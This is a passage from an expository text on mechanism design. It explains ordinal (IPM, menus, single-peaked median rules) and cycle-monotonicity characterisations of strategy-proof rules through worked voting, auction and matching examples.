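# Ordinal, cycle-monotonicity and differential characterisations of strategy-proofness

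## Strategy-proofness, preferences and utility functions

Many collective decisions start from what people report. Voters submit ballots and a rule picks a winner, or bidders submit bids and a rule decides who gets the object and who pays what. The designer wants the result to depend on people's actual preferences, but only the people themselves know these, and someone who understands the rule may do better by misreporting. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Strategy-proofness is studied in mechanism design, the branch of economic theory concerned with how to build rules for people who hold private information.

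Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, described strategic voting as misrepresenting one's preferences to secure an outcome one prefers. He proved that when chance plays no role, every non-dictatorial voting system with at least three possible outcomes allows it. The theorem assumes that voters may have any preferences. If the designer can rule out some preferences or charge people money, many strategy-proof rules exist. Economists have characterised these rules in three ways, using ordinal conditions, cycle monotonicity and differential conditions.

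### Orderings, types and reports

Suppose a committee of five chooses its chair from two candidates, x and y, by range voting. Each member grades each candidate from 1 to 10, and the higher total wins. One member's honest grades are 8 for x and 7 for y, and the other four members' grades add up to 24 for x and 26 for y. If the member grades honestly, y wins by 33 to 32. If the member instead gives x a 10 and y a 1, x wins by 34 to 27. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) uses this same exaggeration to explain why range voting is not strategy-proof. A simple majority vote between x and y avoids this problem because a member's vote affects the result only when the other four are tied, and then a member who prefers x gets x by voting for it.

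Let A be the set of possible outcomes. Each agent has a *preference ordering* R over A, where a R b means that the agent finds a at least as good as b. The ordering is complete, so it ranks every pair of outcomes, and transitive, so a R b and b R c imply a R c. We write a P b when the agent strictly prefers a to b, and a I b when the agent is indifferent between them. The ordering does not measure how much better one outcome is than another.

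A *utility representation* of R is a function u with u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a R b. Any strictly increasing transformation of u, such as its cube, represents the same ordering. The committee member's two sets of grades, (8, 7) and (10, 1), both represent the ordering that puts x above y. The member exploits the fact that swapping one representation for the other can change the outcome under range voting, whereas majority voting uses only the ordering.

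An agent's *type* is the private information on which the outcome is supposed to depend. In the simplest case the type is the agent's preference ordering itself, but often it is a parameter that determines the ordering. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, consider a public project that a community may adopt or reject, where an agent's type is a single real number θ, the project's monetary value to the agent. θ determines how the agent ranks every combination of project and money. The *domain* is the set of types that the designer regards as possible.

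A *direct mechanism* is a function g that takes one reported type from each agent and returns an outcome. Write θ_i for agent i's type and θ_{-i} for the list of everybody else's. The mechanism is strategy-proof when, for every agent i, all types θ_i and θ_i′ in i's domain, and every θ_{-i},

$$g(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\;R(\theta_i)\;g(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}).$$

The left side is the outcome agent i gets by reporting truthfully, the right side is the outcome i gets by reporting θ_i′ instead, and the two are compared using i's true ordering. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin call such a mechanism "straightforward"; the common synonym is now "dominant-strategy incentive compatible".

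The formula contains no utility numbers or probabilities. Since the comparison must hold for every θ_{-i}, an agent can ignore what the others are likely to do, and the designer can ignore what agents believe about each other. More precisely, Dasgupta and colleagues show that truth-telling in a direct mechanism is an equilibrium under every possible set of beliefs if and only if the mechanism is strategy-proof.

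The definition is also weaker than it may look. Truth has to be at least as good as any lie, so an agent may have a lie that does equally well. The lies come from the domain too. Dasgupta and Maskin find this restriction sensible when a planner choosing the level of a public good knows the general shape of people's preferences, and less so in a presidential election, where nobody can stop a voter from submitting an odd ranking. Finally, the definition covers lies by one person at a time. In the public-project model, payments can make truth optimal for each individual, but no payments protect the efficient decision against groups who lie together. (Dasgupta and Maskin build such groups into their own definition. Here strategy-proofness always means the individual version.)

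Real institutions use bids, ballots and negotiations, but a mechanism in which people report their types can replace any procedure that gives every type a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best whatever the others do. A designer could collect types, play each type's dominant strategy on the agent's behalf, and announce the result. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this direct mechanism is strategy-proof and reproduces the original outcomes. However, it may create new dominant strategies that are not truthful, and in one of their examples these lead to an outcome outside the set that the designer wanted. The example relies on agents being indifferent between outcomes, and the problem disappears when orderings are strict.

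### One agent at a time

The definition of strategy-proofness compares outcomes only under the same reports θ_{-i} from the other agents. So one can fix θ_{-i}, treat g as a function of agent i's report alone, and check whether agent i can ever gain by lying. The mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if this one-agent rule is strategy-proof for every agent i and every θ_{-i}.

In the committee, if the other four split three to one, the fifth member can reach only one outcome. If they split two to two, the member can reach both x and y, and an honest vote picks the better one. (The set of reachable outcomes is the agent's menu, which becomes central in the ordinal approach.)

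Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, prove their results for a single agent and then extend them to many agents in about a page. Much of the literature does the same. From here on, a type θ without a subscript belongs to one agent, with everyone else's reports held fixed.

The reduction to one agent covers only incentives. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a seller with several identical units. With one buyer, the seller can post any price schedule that rises with the number of units and let the buyer choose the best deal, and the resulting rule is strategy-proof. With two buyers, each one's schedule will generally depend on the other's report, and the designer must check, for every pair of reports, that the buyers together do not take more units than there are. Fairness and efficiency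 also link agents. Strategy-proofness can still be tested one agent at a time, but a designer cannot build a good mechanism by treating each agent in isolation.

### Money, valuations and quasi-linear preferences

When agents make payments, an outcome for an agent is a pair (x, p), where x is the non-money part (an object, a level of some public good, or nothing) and p is the amount the agent pays. The definitions above still apply, with each agent's ordering now over these pairs.

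Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, set up an auction on this basis. They assume that an agent prefers to pay less for the same object, that the agent prefers any object to no object at the same payment, that the ordering is continuous, and that some change in payment can always compensate for a change of object. It follows that for any object-payment pair z and any object x, exactly one payment makes the agent indifferent between z and getting x at that payment. In general, this payment depends on z.

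*Quasi-linear* preferences are the special case in which the starting point drops out. An ordering is quasi-linear if there is a function v, with v(nothing) = 0, such that

$$(x,p)\;R\;(y,q)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad v(x)-p\;\ge\;v(y)-q.$$

The number v(x) is the agent's *valuation* of x. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, describes it as the most the agent is ready to pay for x. An agent with v(x) = 50 is indifferent between getting x at a price of 50 and getting nothing and paying nothing.

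This makes quasi-linearity a property of the ordering, although people usually write it as a formula for utility. If we represent the same agent by the cube of v(x) − p, the agent is still indifferent at a price of 50, so the valuation is still 50.

The substantive assumption in quasi-linearity is that willingness to pay does not depend on what the agent has already paid. A buyer violates it if, for example, she ranks outcomes by the money she has left, counted double if she owns a certain painting. With 100 in cash, she would pay up to 50 for the painting, since 50 with it is as good to her as 100 without it. If she has already paid 40 for something else, she has 60 left and would pay at most 30. A quasi-linear buyer with a valuation of 50 would still pay up to 50. Kazumura and colleagues think quasi-linearity is reasonable when payments are small, but unrealistic for the sale of mines or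 radio spectrum, where the sums are large and bidders run into budget limits.

The papers use different sign conventions. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, write utility as the valuation plus a transfer that the agent receives. Here p is always what the agent pays, so utility is the valuation minus p.

### Characterising a mechanism, or only its allocation rule

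With money in the picture, a mechanism splits into two parts, g(θ) = (f(θ), p(θ)). The *allocation rule* f picks the non-money outcome for each report, and the *payment rule* p says what the agent pays. If preferences are quasi-linear and v_θ denotes the valuation of type θ, strategy-proofness for one agent says that for all types θ and θ′,

$$v_\theta(f(\theta))-p(\theta)\;\ge\;v_\theta(f(\theta'))-p(\theta').$$

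Suppose a seller gives one object to whoever reports the highest valuation, and consider a bidder whose highest rival report is 60. If the winner pays the highest losing report, the bidder can either get the object for 60 or get nothing and pay nothing, and cannot change that price. Reporting truthfully gets the bidder the better of these two outcomes. If the winner instead pays their own report, a bidder who values the object at 100 does better by reporting 61 than by reporting 100. Both auctions use the same allocation rule, but only the first is strategy-proof.

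An allocation rule is *implementable* if at least one payment rule makes truthful reporting optimal for every type. Giving the object to the highest reporter is implementable, as the auction just described shows, but giving it to the lowest reporter is not. Suppose the lowest of the other reports is 60, so that a bidder who reports 50 wins and one who reports 70 loses. A bidder of type 50 will report truthfully only if winning costs at most 50 more than losing, and a bidder of type 70 only if it costs at least 70 more, so no payment rule makes truthful reporting optimal for both.

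The question "which rules are strategy-proof?" has two readings. One is about which complete mechanisms, payments included, are strategy-proof, and the other is about which allocation rules *some* payments would make strategy-proof. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a mechanism (f, p) "truth-telling" if it is strategy-proof, and a rule f "truthful" if a suitable p exists. The two readings coincide in a vote without money, where there are no payments to find, but they differ in an auction. There, one condition can look stronger or weaker than another only because one applies to mechanisms and the other to allocation rules, a difference that many loose comparisons between the approaches overlook.

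Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin take the first reading and follow the ordinal approach. Their condition, independent person-by-person monotonicity, is stated only in terms of orderings and restricts which outcomes a rule may choose after one agent's ordering changes. Payments need no separate treatment because an outcome can include them.

In *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context*, Rochet (1987) shows that, when utility is quasilinear, an allocation rule is implementable exactly when it satisfies cycle monotonicity, which requires that certain sums of valuation differences around every finite cycle of types never exceed zero.

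The differential approach of Laffont and Maskin assumes that valuations and mechanisms are smooth, and expresses truth-telling as a differential equation for how an agent's payment must change as the report changes the allocation. It falls somewhere between the two readings because it starts from an allocation rule, as Rochet does, but then solves for the payments.

The three characterisations are consistent with one another but differ in the preferences they cover. The ordinal condition applies to any preferences, Rochet's to all quasi-linear ones, and Laffont and Maskin's equations to quasi-linear preferences that vary smoothly with a single number. Cycle monotonicity adds and subtracts valuations, whereas the ordinal condition uses only orderings. But a valuation is a point of indifference in an ordering over pairs of outcomes and payments, so it is not obvious that the numbers add any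 information.

The characterisations also differ in how much checking they require. The definition of strategy-proofness involves comparing types two at a time, Rochet's condition must hold for cycles of every length, and a differential equation concerns only reports very close to the truth. Whether the shorter checks are enough depends heavily on the domain.

Rochet's sums and Laffont and Maskin's equations both start from the expression v(x) − p, which is not available for the buyer with the painting. More recent work that drops quasi-linearity has returned to conditions on whole mechanisms. Goswami (2024), in *Optimal Strategy-proof Mechanisms on Single-crossing Domains*, starts from a single buyer's preferences over pairs of payment and probability of winning, with no underlying valuation function. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020), in *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, characterise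 strategy-proof mechanisms by a monotonicity property, and find that in their model exactly one payment rule implements each implementable allocation rule. With quasi-linear preferences the payment rule is never unique, because adding an amount to an agent's payment that does not depend on that agent's report leaves incentives unchanged.

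## The ordinal approach: conditions on preference orderings alone

Each comparison in the definition of strategy-proofness is between two outcomes for a single agent, and the agent's ordering settles it. The ordinal approach therefore uses only orderings. Gibbard took this approach in 1973, proving his theorem for game forms, which he defined as games "without utilities attached to outcomes".

Utility numbers are not just unnecessary here. A strategy-proof rule can hardly use them. Suppose a designer collects utility functions, and u and u′ both represent the ordering R. With the other reports fixed, the agent gets a by reporting u and b by reporting u′. If u is the truth, strategy-proofness requires a R b, and if u′ is the truth, it requires b R a. So the agent is indifferent between a and b, and if the ordering is strict, a and b are the same outcome. Range voting fails this test, as the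 committee's choice of chair showed. (Lotteries complicate the argument, because a ranking of lotteries depends on more than the ranking of their prizes.)

Orderings also describe more people's preferences. The buyer of the painting has no single valuation for it, but she has an ordering over pairs of object and payment, so an ordinal condition applies to her without modification.

### Independent person-by-person monotonicity

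In this section a type is an ordering R_i from agent i's domain, R is a list with one ordering per agent, and g(R) is the outcome, including any payments. Dasgupta and colleagues state their condition for rules that pick a single outcome for each list. Such a rule satisfies *independent person-by-person monotonicity* (IPM) if, for every list R, every agent i, every R_i′ in i's domain and all outcomes a and b,

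$$\text{if } g(R)=a \text{ and } (a\,R_i\,b \Rightarrow a\,P_i'\,b),\ \text{ then } g(R_i',R_{-i})\neq b.$$

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so the bracket holds exactly when the agent strictly prefers b to a under the old ordering R_i or strictly prefers a to b under the new ordering R_i′. In either case, the outcome must not switch from a to b when the agent's ordering changes from R_i to R_i′.

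Dasgupta and colleagues also explain IPM in words, but this verbal version is weaker than their formula. It covers an agent who finds the chosen outcome a at least as good as b, and whose ordering then changes to one that ranks a strictly above b. It leaves out an agent who preferred b all along. Suppose there is one agent and two outcomes, and the rule always picks the outcome the agent likes less. The verbal version never applies, because the agent never finds the chosen outcome at least as good as the other, so it allows this absurd rule, which the formula excludes.

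By their Theorem 4.3.1, a single-valued rule is truthfully implementable in dominant strategies if and only if it satisfies IPM. For a single-valued rule, truthful implementation means that the rule itself is strategy-proof as a direct mechanism. The theorem holds on any domain, and the proof is a few lines in each direction.

Suppose first that g satisfies IPM but some agent can gain by lying. Then reporting the true ordering R_i gives a, reporting R_i′ gives b, and b P_i a. We apply IPM starting from the report R_i′, where the outcome is b, and change the report to R_i. Because the agent strictly prefers b to a under R_i, the bracket holds with a and b exchanged and the two orderings exchanged, so IPM rules out a as the outcome at R. But a is the outcome at R, so no agent can gain by lying.

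Suppose that g is strategy-proof, that g(R) = a, and that the bracket holds. If reporting R_i′ produced b, an agent with true ordering R_i could get b by lying, so strategy-proofness would require a R_i b, and the bracket would then give a P_i′ b. But an agent with true ordering R_i′ could get a by reporting R_i, so strategy-proofness would also require b R_i′ a, which contradicts a P_i′ b. Reporting R_i′ therefore does not produce b.

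IPM also rules out the auction in which the winner pays their own bid, assuming only that bidders prefer to pay less. If the highest rival bid is 60, a bidder who reports 61 gets the object for 61. A bidder of type 100 strictly prefers this to getting the object for 100, so IPM forbids the outcome "object for 100" when that bidder reports 100, but the auction produces that outcome.

Dasgupta and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that allow several acceptable outcomes for each list. Such a rule is truthfully implementable if and only if some selection of one acceptable outcome per list satisfies IPM.

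### Is IPM only strategy-proofness in other words?

IPM is very nearly a restatement of strategy-proofness. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, call the result "straightforward" and give IPM a shorter wording: if g(R) = a and a P_i′ b, then g(R_i′, R_{-i}) ≠ b. If R_i′ is the true preference and R_i is the lie, this is the contrapositive of the definition of strategy-proofness. The shorter wording mentions only one of the two cases in the original bracket, but the other follows by exchanging R_i and R_i′, so the two wordings are equivalent.

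Testing a rule with IPM therefore takes as much work as testing it against the definition of strategy-proofness. With ten outcomes and strict orderings, an agent has 3,628,800 possible reports, and both tests involve the same comparisons between them. Whether checking only a few misreports near the truth would be enough depends on the domain. IPM also does not help a designer who has an allocation rule and wants to know whether suitable payments exist, because it applies only to complete mechanisms.

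This is a fair criticism of IPM but a poor one of the ordinal approach. A condition that is both necessary and sufficient on every domain cannot be much more informative than the definition. On a domain with two orderings, strategy-proofness for one agent consists of two comparisons, and a clever condition has nothing to replace them with. The informative ordinal results add structure. Some organise the comparisons around the outcomes an agent can reach, and others fix a domain and list every strategy-proof rule on it. (Adding structure also relates IPM to Maskin monotonicity, the corresponding condition for Nash equilibrium, on rich domains.)

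### Menus

Fix the reports R_{-i} of the other agents. Agent i's *menu* is the set of outcomes that i can reach:

$$M_i(R_{-i})=\{g(R_i,R_{-i}) : R_i \text{ in } i\text{'s domain}\}.$$

A rule is strategy-proof if and only if every agent always receives a best item, by their reported ordering, from this menu. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, credit the result to Peter Hammond (1979). To prove it, suppose the rule is strategy-proof. Agent i could get any item on the menu by making some report, so the truthful outcome is at least as good as all of them. Conversely, suppose agents always receive a best item from their menus. An agent's menu depends only on the others' reports, so a lie can only bring an item from the same menu, and none is better than the one the agent gets by telling the truth.

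Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo divide three rooms, north, east and south. Ana's favourite is north, Cleo's is east, and Ben ranks north first, east second and south third. If they choose in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Ben's menu is {east, south} and he gets east. Now suppose instead that each room goes first to someone who lists it as their favourite, with the same order breaking ties, and the leftover rooms then go to the others. Ben's menu is still {east, south}, since he could get east by listing it first and winning the tie against Cleo. But if he reports truthfully, Ana gets north, Cleo gets east, and he is left with south. He does not get the best item on his menu, so this rule is not strategy-proof.

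Every strategy-proof rule can be described in terms of menus, though a usable description can be hard to find. Deferred acceptance, which matches doctors to hospitals in the United States, is an example. Applicants propose to institutions in order of preference, and each institution tentatively keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest. Truth-telling is optimal for applicants, but this is not obvious from the procedure. Gonczarowski and colleagues found a menu description that makes it obvious. It removes one applicant and runs the procedure on the others with the institutions proposing. The removed applicant's menu is every institution that prefers this applicant to the one it received.

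In one of their examples, three applicants, Dana, Eli and Fay, compete for one place at each of two hospitals, H1 and H2. Eli prefers H1 and Fay prefers H2. H1 ranks Fay, then Dana, then Eli, while H2 ranks Eli, then Dana, then Fay. Without Dana, the hospitals propose to Fay and Eli, who have no better offers and accept. Each hospital prefers its match to Dana, so her menu is empty. The usual procedure, in which applicants propose, makes this harder to see. If Dana proposes to H1, it drops Eli for her. Eli then proposes to H2, which drops Fay, and Fay proposes to H1, which drops Dana.

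When outcomes include payments, the menu becomes a price list. If a menu contained the same object at two different prices, some type would receive it at the higher price when reporting truthfully, and would lie to get the lower one. So each object has at most one price for agent i, and this price depends only on the others' reports. Economists call this the *taxation principle*, in the tradition of Hammond and Roger Guesnerie, because people facing a tax schedule likewise choose how much to earn, and the schedule fixes the tax. Hammond's characterisation was for large economies, as *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) points out. With finitely many agents, the price list generally changes with the other agents' reports. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) uses the principle for auctions of many items, with one price for every bundle and an infinite price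 for bundles that the bidder cannot have.

The derivation of the price list assumes only that the agent prefers to pay less, not that preferences are quasi-linear, so the painting buyer also faces a price list.

Menus also allow welfare comparisons without utility numbers. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, compare two strategy-proof mechanisms on domains where each outcome that matters to an agent is the strict favourite under some possible ordering. They show that the first mechanism is at least as good for an agent as the second, whatever everyone's preferences, if and only if the agent's menu under the first always includes their menu under the second. Nobody does worse by choosing from a larger set. Conversely, if the first menu lacks an item x that is on the second, an agent whose favourite is x gets it under the second mechanism and something worse under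 the first.

### Unrestricted preferences

The three room-seekers receive different rooms, so their menus can differ a good deal. Voters all receive the same outcome, which must therefore be a best item on every voter's menu. On the unrestricted domain, only dictatorships meet this requirement.

Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, traces the use of menus in voting theory to the early 1980s, when they were called option sets. He credits Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*, with reviving the subject by using menus to prove a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. For two voters with strict orderings over finitely many outcomes, menus give a complete proof in four steps. Suppose all strict orderings are possible, g is strategy-proof, and at least three outcomes each win for some pair of reports. Let M(R_1)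 be voter 2's menu when voter 1 reports R_1.

1. If both voters rank x first, x wins. By assumption x wins for some pair of reports. Keep voter 2's report from that pair. Then x is on voter 1's menu, so a voter 1 whose favourite is x gets it. Now keep this new report of voter 1. Then x is on voter 2's menu, so a voter 2 whose favourite is x gets it too. It follows that M(R_1) always contains voter 1's favourite.

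2. M(R_1) depends only on voter 1's favourite. Suppose R_1 and R_1′ both rank x first, but y is on M(R_1) and not on M(R_1′). Let voter 2 rank y first and x second. Then y wins if voter 1 reports R_1, and x wins if voter 1 reports R_1′. A voter 1 with the true ordering R_1 would report R_1′.

3. If voter 1's favourite is x, M(R_1) contains either x alone or every outcome. Suppose it contains some other outcome y but lacks z. By step 2, we may let voter 1 rank x first and z second without changing the menu. Let voter 2 rank z first and y second, so that y wins. If voter 1 pretended that z was their favourite, z would win by step 1, and voter 1 prefers z to y.

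4. The menu is of the same kind for all favourites. Suppose that M(R_1) contains x alone when voter 1's favourite is x, but every outcome when the favourite is w. Take a third outcome z. Let voter 1 rank w first and x second, and let voter 2 rank z first. Then z wins, but x would win if voter 1 pretended that x was their favourite.

So either voter 1 is a dictator, because voter 2's menu is always just voter 1's favourite, or voter 2 is a dictator, because the menu always contains every outcome. Step 4 needs the third outcome. With only two outcomes, x and y, the rule "elect y if both voters want it, and x otherwise" is strategy-proof. Voter 2's menu is then {x} when voter 1 wants x, and {x, y} when voter 1 wants y.

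Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, proves the theorem for any number of voters in three lemmas. A group is decisive if an outcome wins whenever everyone in the group ranks it first. The whole electorate is decisive by the argument in step 1. Ninjbat shows that every decisive group of two or more voters contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating the argument leads to a single decisive voter.

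Dasgupta and colleagues use IPM to prove the same theorem. They show that a strategy-proof rule on this domain always picks the top alternative in a collective ranking of the kind Kenneth Arrow studied, and this ranking must be dictatorial by Arrow's impossibility theorem. IPM is therefore useful in proving a substantial result, even though it is close to the definition of strategy-proofness.

If voters may be indifferent between alternatives, a dictator can have several favourites, and the rule must still pick one of them. Larsson and Svensson (2006), in *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, characterise the strategy-proof rules in this case by combining sequential dictatorship with a form of voting by committees.

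Dictatorship can be unavoidable even when consumers care only about their own goods. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that in such an economy with two consumers and two goods, every strategy-proof rule with efficient outcomes gives everything to the same consumer, whatever the reports. They state the result for any number of consumers, but it fails for three. Suppose the third consumer's report decides which of the other two gets everything. The first two cannot influence the outcome and the third always gets nothing, so nobody can gain by lying. The outcome is efficient, yet none of the three is a dictator. In Basteck and Lojkine's terms, the third consumer has power over the others but no freedom, because the third consumer's own menu contains only one option, which is to receive nothing.

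### Single-peaked preferences

Voting works much better when the outcomes lie on a line and preferences are *single-peaked*. Each voter then has one favourite point, the peak, and prefers the nearer of any two points on the same side of it. Voters may rank points on opposite sides in either order. For example, a voter with a peak of 22 degrees must prefer 20 to 19 but may rank 20 above or below 23.

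Suppose five people share an office and want temperatures of 17, 19, 20, 22 and 25 degrees. If they set the thermostat to the average, they get 20.6, and the person who wants 22 can get exactly 22 by asking for 29. If they set it to the median, they get 20, and the same person's menu consists of the temperatures from 19 to 20. Asking for more than 20 leaves the median at 20, and asking for less lowers it. The best point on this menu for someone with a peak of 22 is 20, which they get by asking for 22.

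This depends on the domain. Someone whose favourite is 22 but who prefers 19 to 20 has the same menu and would do better by asking for 19. Such an ordering is not single-peaked, and the median is not strategy-proof on a domain that includes it.

In 1980, Hervé Moulin characterised all strategy-proof rules on this domain that ask voters only for their peaks. Weymark shows that this restriction excludes no strategy-proof rules if every point between two possible outcomes is also a possible outcome, because a strategy-proof rule then depends only on the peaks. Without this condition, a peak may lie in a gap between possible outcomes, and two voters with that peak may prefer different edges of the gap. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (2026) has to deal with such gaps when it analyses menus without assuming that only peaks count.

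Moulin's best-known theorem is that a rule treating all n voters alike is strategy-proof if and only if there are n + 1 fixed points α_0, …, α_n, which Moulin called phantom voters, such that the outcome is always the median of the n reported peaks and the n + 1 phantoms. Suppose three committee members decide what percentage of a budget to spend on parks, and their peaks are 20, 80 and 90. With phantoms at 0, 0, 100 and 100, the phantoms cancel out and the outcome is the ordinary median, 80. With phantoms at 0, 0, 0 and 100, it is the lowest peak, 20. With phantoms at 0, 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100, it is 66⅔, which is not any member's peak.

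All these rules are strategy-proof for the same reason as the office median. When one voter's report varies, the other n − 1 reports and the n + 1 phantoms stay fixed, giving 2n fixed numbers. The median of these numbers and the voter's report lies between the two middle fixed numbers, and equals the report if the report lies there. So the voter's menu is the interval between those two numbers, and the rule picks the point in it closest to the voter's reported peak.

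Showing that no other rules qualify is harder. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2023) do so in *New characterizations of strategy-proofness under single-peakedness* using extreme ballots. Suppose a committee member's peak is below the outcome, and the member reports 0 instead. The outcome cannot fall, because some single-peaked ordering with the original peak ranks the lower outcome above the old one, and a member with that ordering would gain by reporting 0. The outcome cannot rise either, because a member whose true peak is 0 could then lower it by reporting the original peak. So it stays the same. Likewise, replacing a peak above the outcome with 100 changes nothing.

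One can therefore move every ballot above the outcome to 100 and every ballot below it to 0 without changing the outcome. The outcomes when every ballot is 0 or 100 thus determine the entire rule. Jennings and colleagues call the function that lists these outcomes a phantom function, and they show that strategy-proof rules correspond one to one to phantom functions that never decrease when a voter moves from 0 to 100. If the rule treats voters alike, only the number k of voters at 100 matters. This leaves n + 1 outcomes, which are Moulin's phantoms, where α_k is the outcome when k voters ask for 100 and the rest for 0.

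The same method covers rules that favour some voters, for which Moulin had only a more complicated formula. Suppose there are two voters, and the outcome is 70 if only voter 1 asks for 100, 30 if only voter 2 does, 100 if both do and 0 if neither does. For any other reports, Jennings and colleagues order the voters from highest peak to lowest, move them to 100 one at a time in that order, and use the outcomes, starting with the one where neither asks for 100, as the phantoms. If voter 1 wants 90 and voter 2 wants 20, the phantoms are 0, 70 and 100, and the median of these and the two peaks is 70. If the voters exchange peaks, the phantoms are 0, 30 and 100, and the outcome is 30.

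Moulin's theorem requires a new set of phantoms for every size of electorate. Jennings and colleagues replace them with a single non-decreasing function h, the grading curve, which turns the share of voters who want at least a certain level into a level. With outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

$$\text{outcome}=\sup\Big\{y : h\Big(\tfrac{\text{number of voters with peak}\,\ge\, y}{n}\Big)\ge y\Big\}.$$

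If h(s) = s, the outcome is the highest y such that at least a share y of the voters want y or more. For the peaks 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, two thirds of the voters want 2/3 or more, and no higher y meets the condition, so the outcome is 2/3, as with the evenly spaced phantoms. Jennings and colleagues call this rule the linear median. They also prove that the same curve works for electorates of every size exactly when the rule treats voters alike and is consistent, meaning that if two separate groups would each choose the same outcome, they would also choose it when combined.

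If two of three committee members want to spend the whole budget on parks and the third wants to spend nothing on them, the linear median allocates two thirds of the budget to parks. Jennings and colleagues show that it is the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional in this sense.

The linear median also depends on the scale. If the committee measured park spending on a stretched scale, evenly spaced phantoms would generally produce a different amount of money. Jennings and colleagues prove that the only non-constant, strategy-proof rules that treat voters alike and are unaffected by any such stretching are those that pick the k-th highest peak for some fixed k, as the ordinary median does. This invariance condition restricts how the designer may use the scale of outcomes. Neither the condition nor the evenly spaced phantoms require any information about the voters beyond their orderings.

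## Rochet's cycle monotonicity: which allocation rules payments can support

The median rule and its relatives are strategy-proof without payments. A designer who can charge people often starts with an attractive allocation rule and must then find payments that make it strategy-proof. Rochet's theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such payments to exist, stated only in terms of the allocation rule and the valuations.

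### The theorem

With the other agents' reports fixed as before, let f(θ) be the non-money outcome when the agent reports θ. Write

$$\Delta(\theta,\theta')=v_\theta(f(\theta'))-v_\theta(f(\theta))$$

for what type θ would gain, before payments, by reporting θ′. This number is negative if type θ values its own outcome more. A *cycle* is a finite list of types θ_1, …, θ_n that returns to its start, so that θ_{n+1} = θ_1. The rule f satisfies *cycle monotonicity* if, for every cycle,

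$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta(\theta_k,\theta_{k+1})\;\le\;0.$$

Cycle monotonicity requires that, if every type in a cycle takes the next type's outcome, the gains and losses add up to zero or less. Rochet proved that, with quasi-linear preferences, an allocation rule is implementable if and only if it satisfies this condition.

Rochet points out that the only assumption about preferences is quasi-linearity. Types need not be numbers or have any order, and there may be infinitely many types and outcomes. In Andraos and Ghossoub's *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (2026), for example, a customer's type fixes their loss distribution and attitude to risk, and an outcome is a function giving the part of each possible loss that the customer bears. Under the theory of risk they use, a sure premium lowers utility by exactly its own amount, so preferences are quasi-linear.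 An insurer can then find premiums that support a menu of such contracts exactly when the cycle condition holds.

When there are infinitely many types, the theorem gives a premium for each one, but the resulting schedule could be too irregular for the insurer to calculate an average premium. They also show that this does not happen when the type space is compact and utility varies continuously.

### Adding up the constraints

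Rearranging the strategy-proofness inequality for quasi-linear preferences gives

$$p(\theta')-p(\theta)\;\ge\;\Delta(\theta,\theta'),$$

so a lie must raise the payment by at least as much as it raises the value of the outcome. Now add these inequalities around a cycle. Each payment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left sides sum to zero, and the gains on the right can sum to at most zero. Cycle monotonicity is therefore necessary.

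The following rule violates it. There are three types and three goods.

| Type | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Good received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | a |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | b |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | c |

To separate types 1 and 2, b must cost between 1 and 2 more than a. Type 1 values b at 1 more than a, so it will claim to be type 2 if the price difference is smaller than 1. Type 2 values b at 2 more than a, so it will claim to be type 1 if the difference is larger than 2. By the same calculation, c must cost between 1 and 2 more than b to separate types 2 and 3, and a must cost between 1 and 2 more than c to separate types 3 and 1. The designer can meet any one of these requirements but not all three, because together they require b to cost at least 1 more than a, c at least 2 more than a, and a at least 3 more than itself.

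This can also happen with a continuum of types. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, describe a similar rule for types that lie along the three sides of a triangle. The corner types value (a, b, c) at (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) and receive a, b and c respectively. Every pair of types on the triangle passes the test, but the gains around the three corners sum to 3.

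### Why the condition involves cycles

IPM and the definition of strategy-proofness compare two types at a time, and two types are enough to reject any particular price list for the three goods. If the designer proposes prices of 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c, type 3 can get a, worth 3, for nothing instead of paying 2 for c, worth 2. If the designer then lowers the price of c to 0, type 3 still prefers a, and type 2 now prefers c to b. The pair of types that rules out a price list varies from list to list, so proving that all price lists fail requires removing the prices from the inequalities, which is why cycles appear.

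Gui, Müller and Vohra (2004), in *Dominant Strategy Mechanisms with Multidimensional Types*, relate this to the Farkas lemma, which states that a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them, with non-negative weights, gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 3. Each incentive constraint contains one payment with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. If the payments cancel in a combination, the constraints leading into each type have the same total weight as those leading out of it, so the combination splits into cycles. Therefore, if no cycle has a positive sum, no combination of the constraints is contradictory and suitable payments exist.

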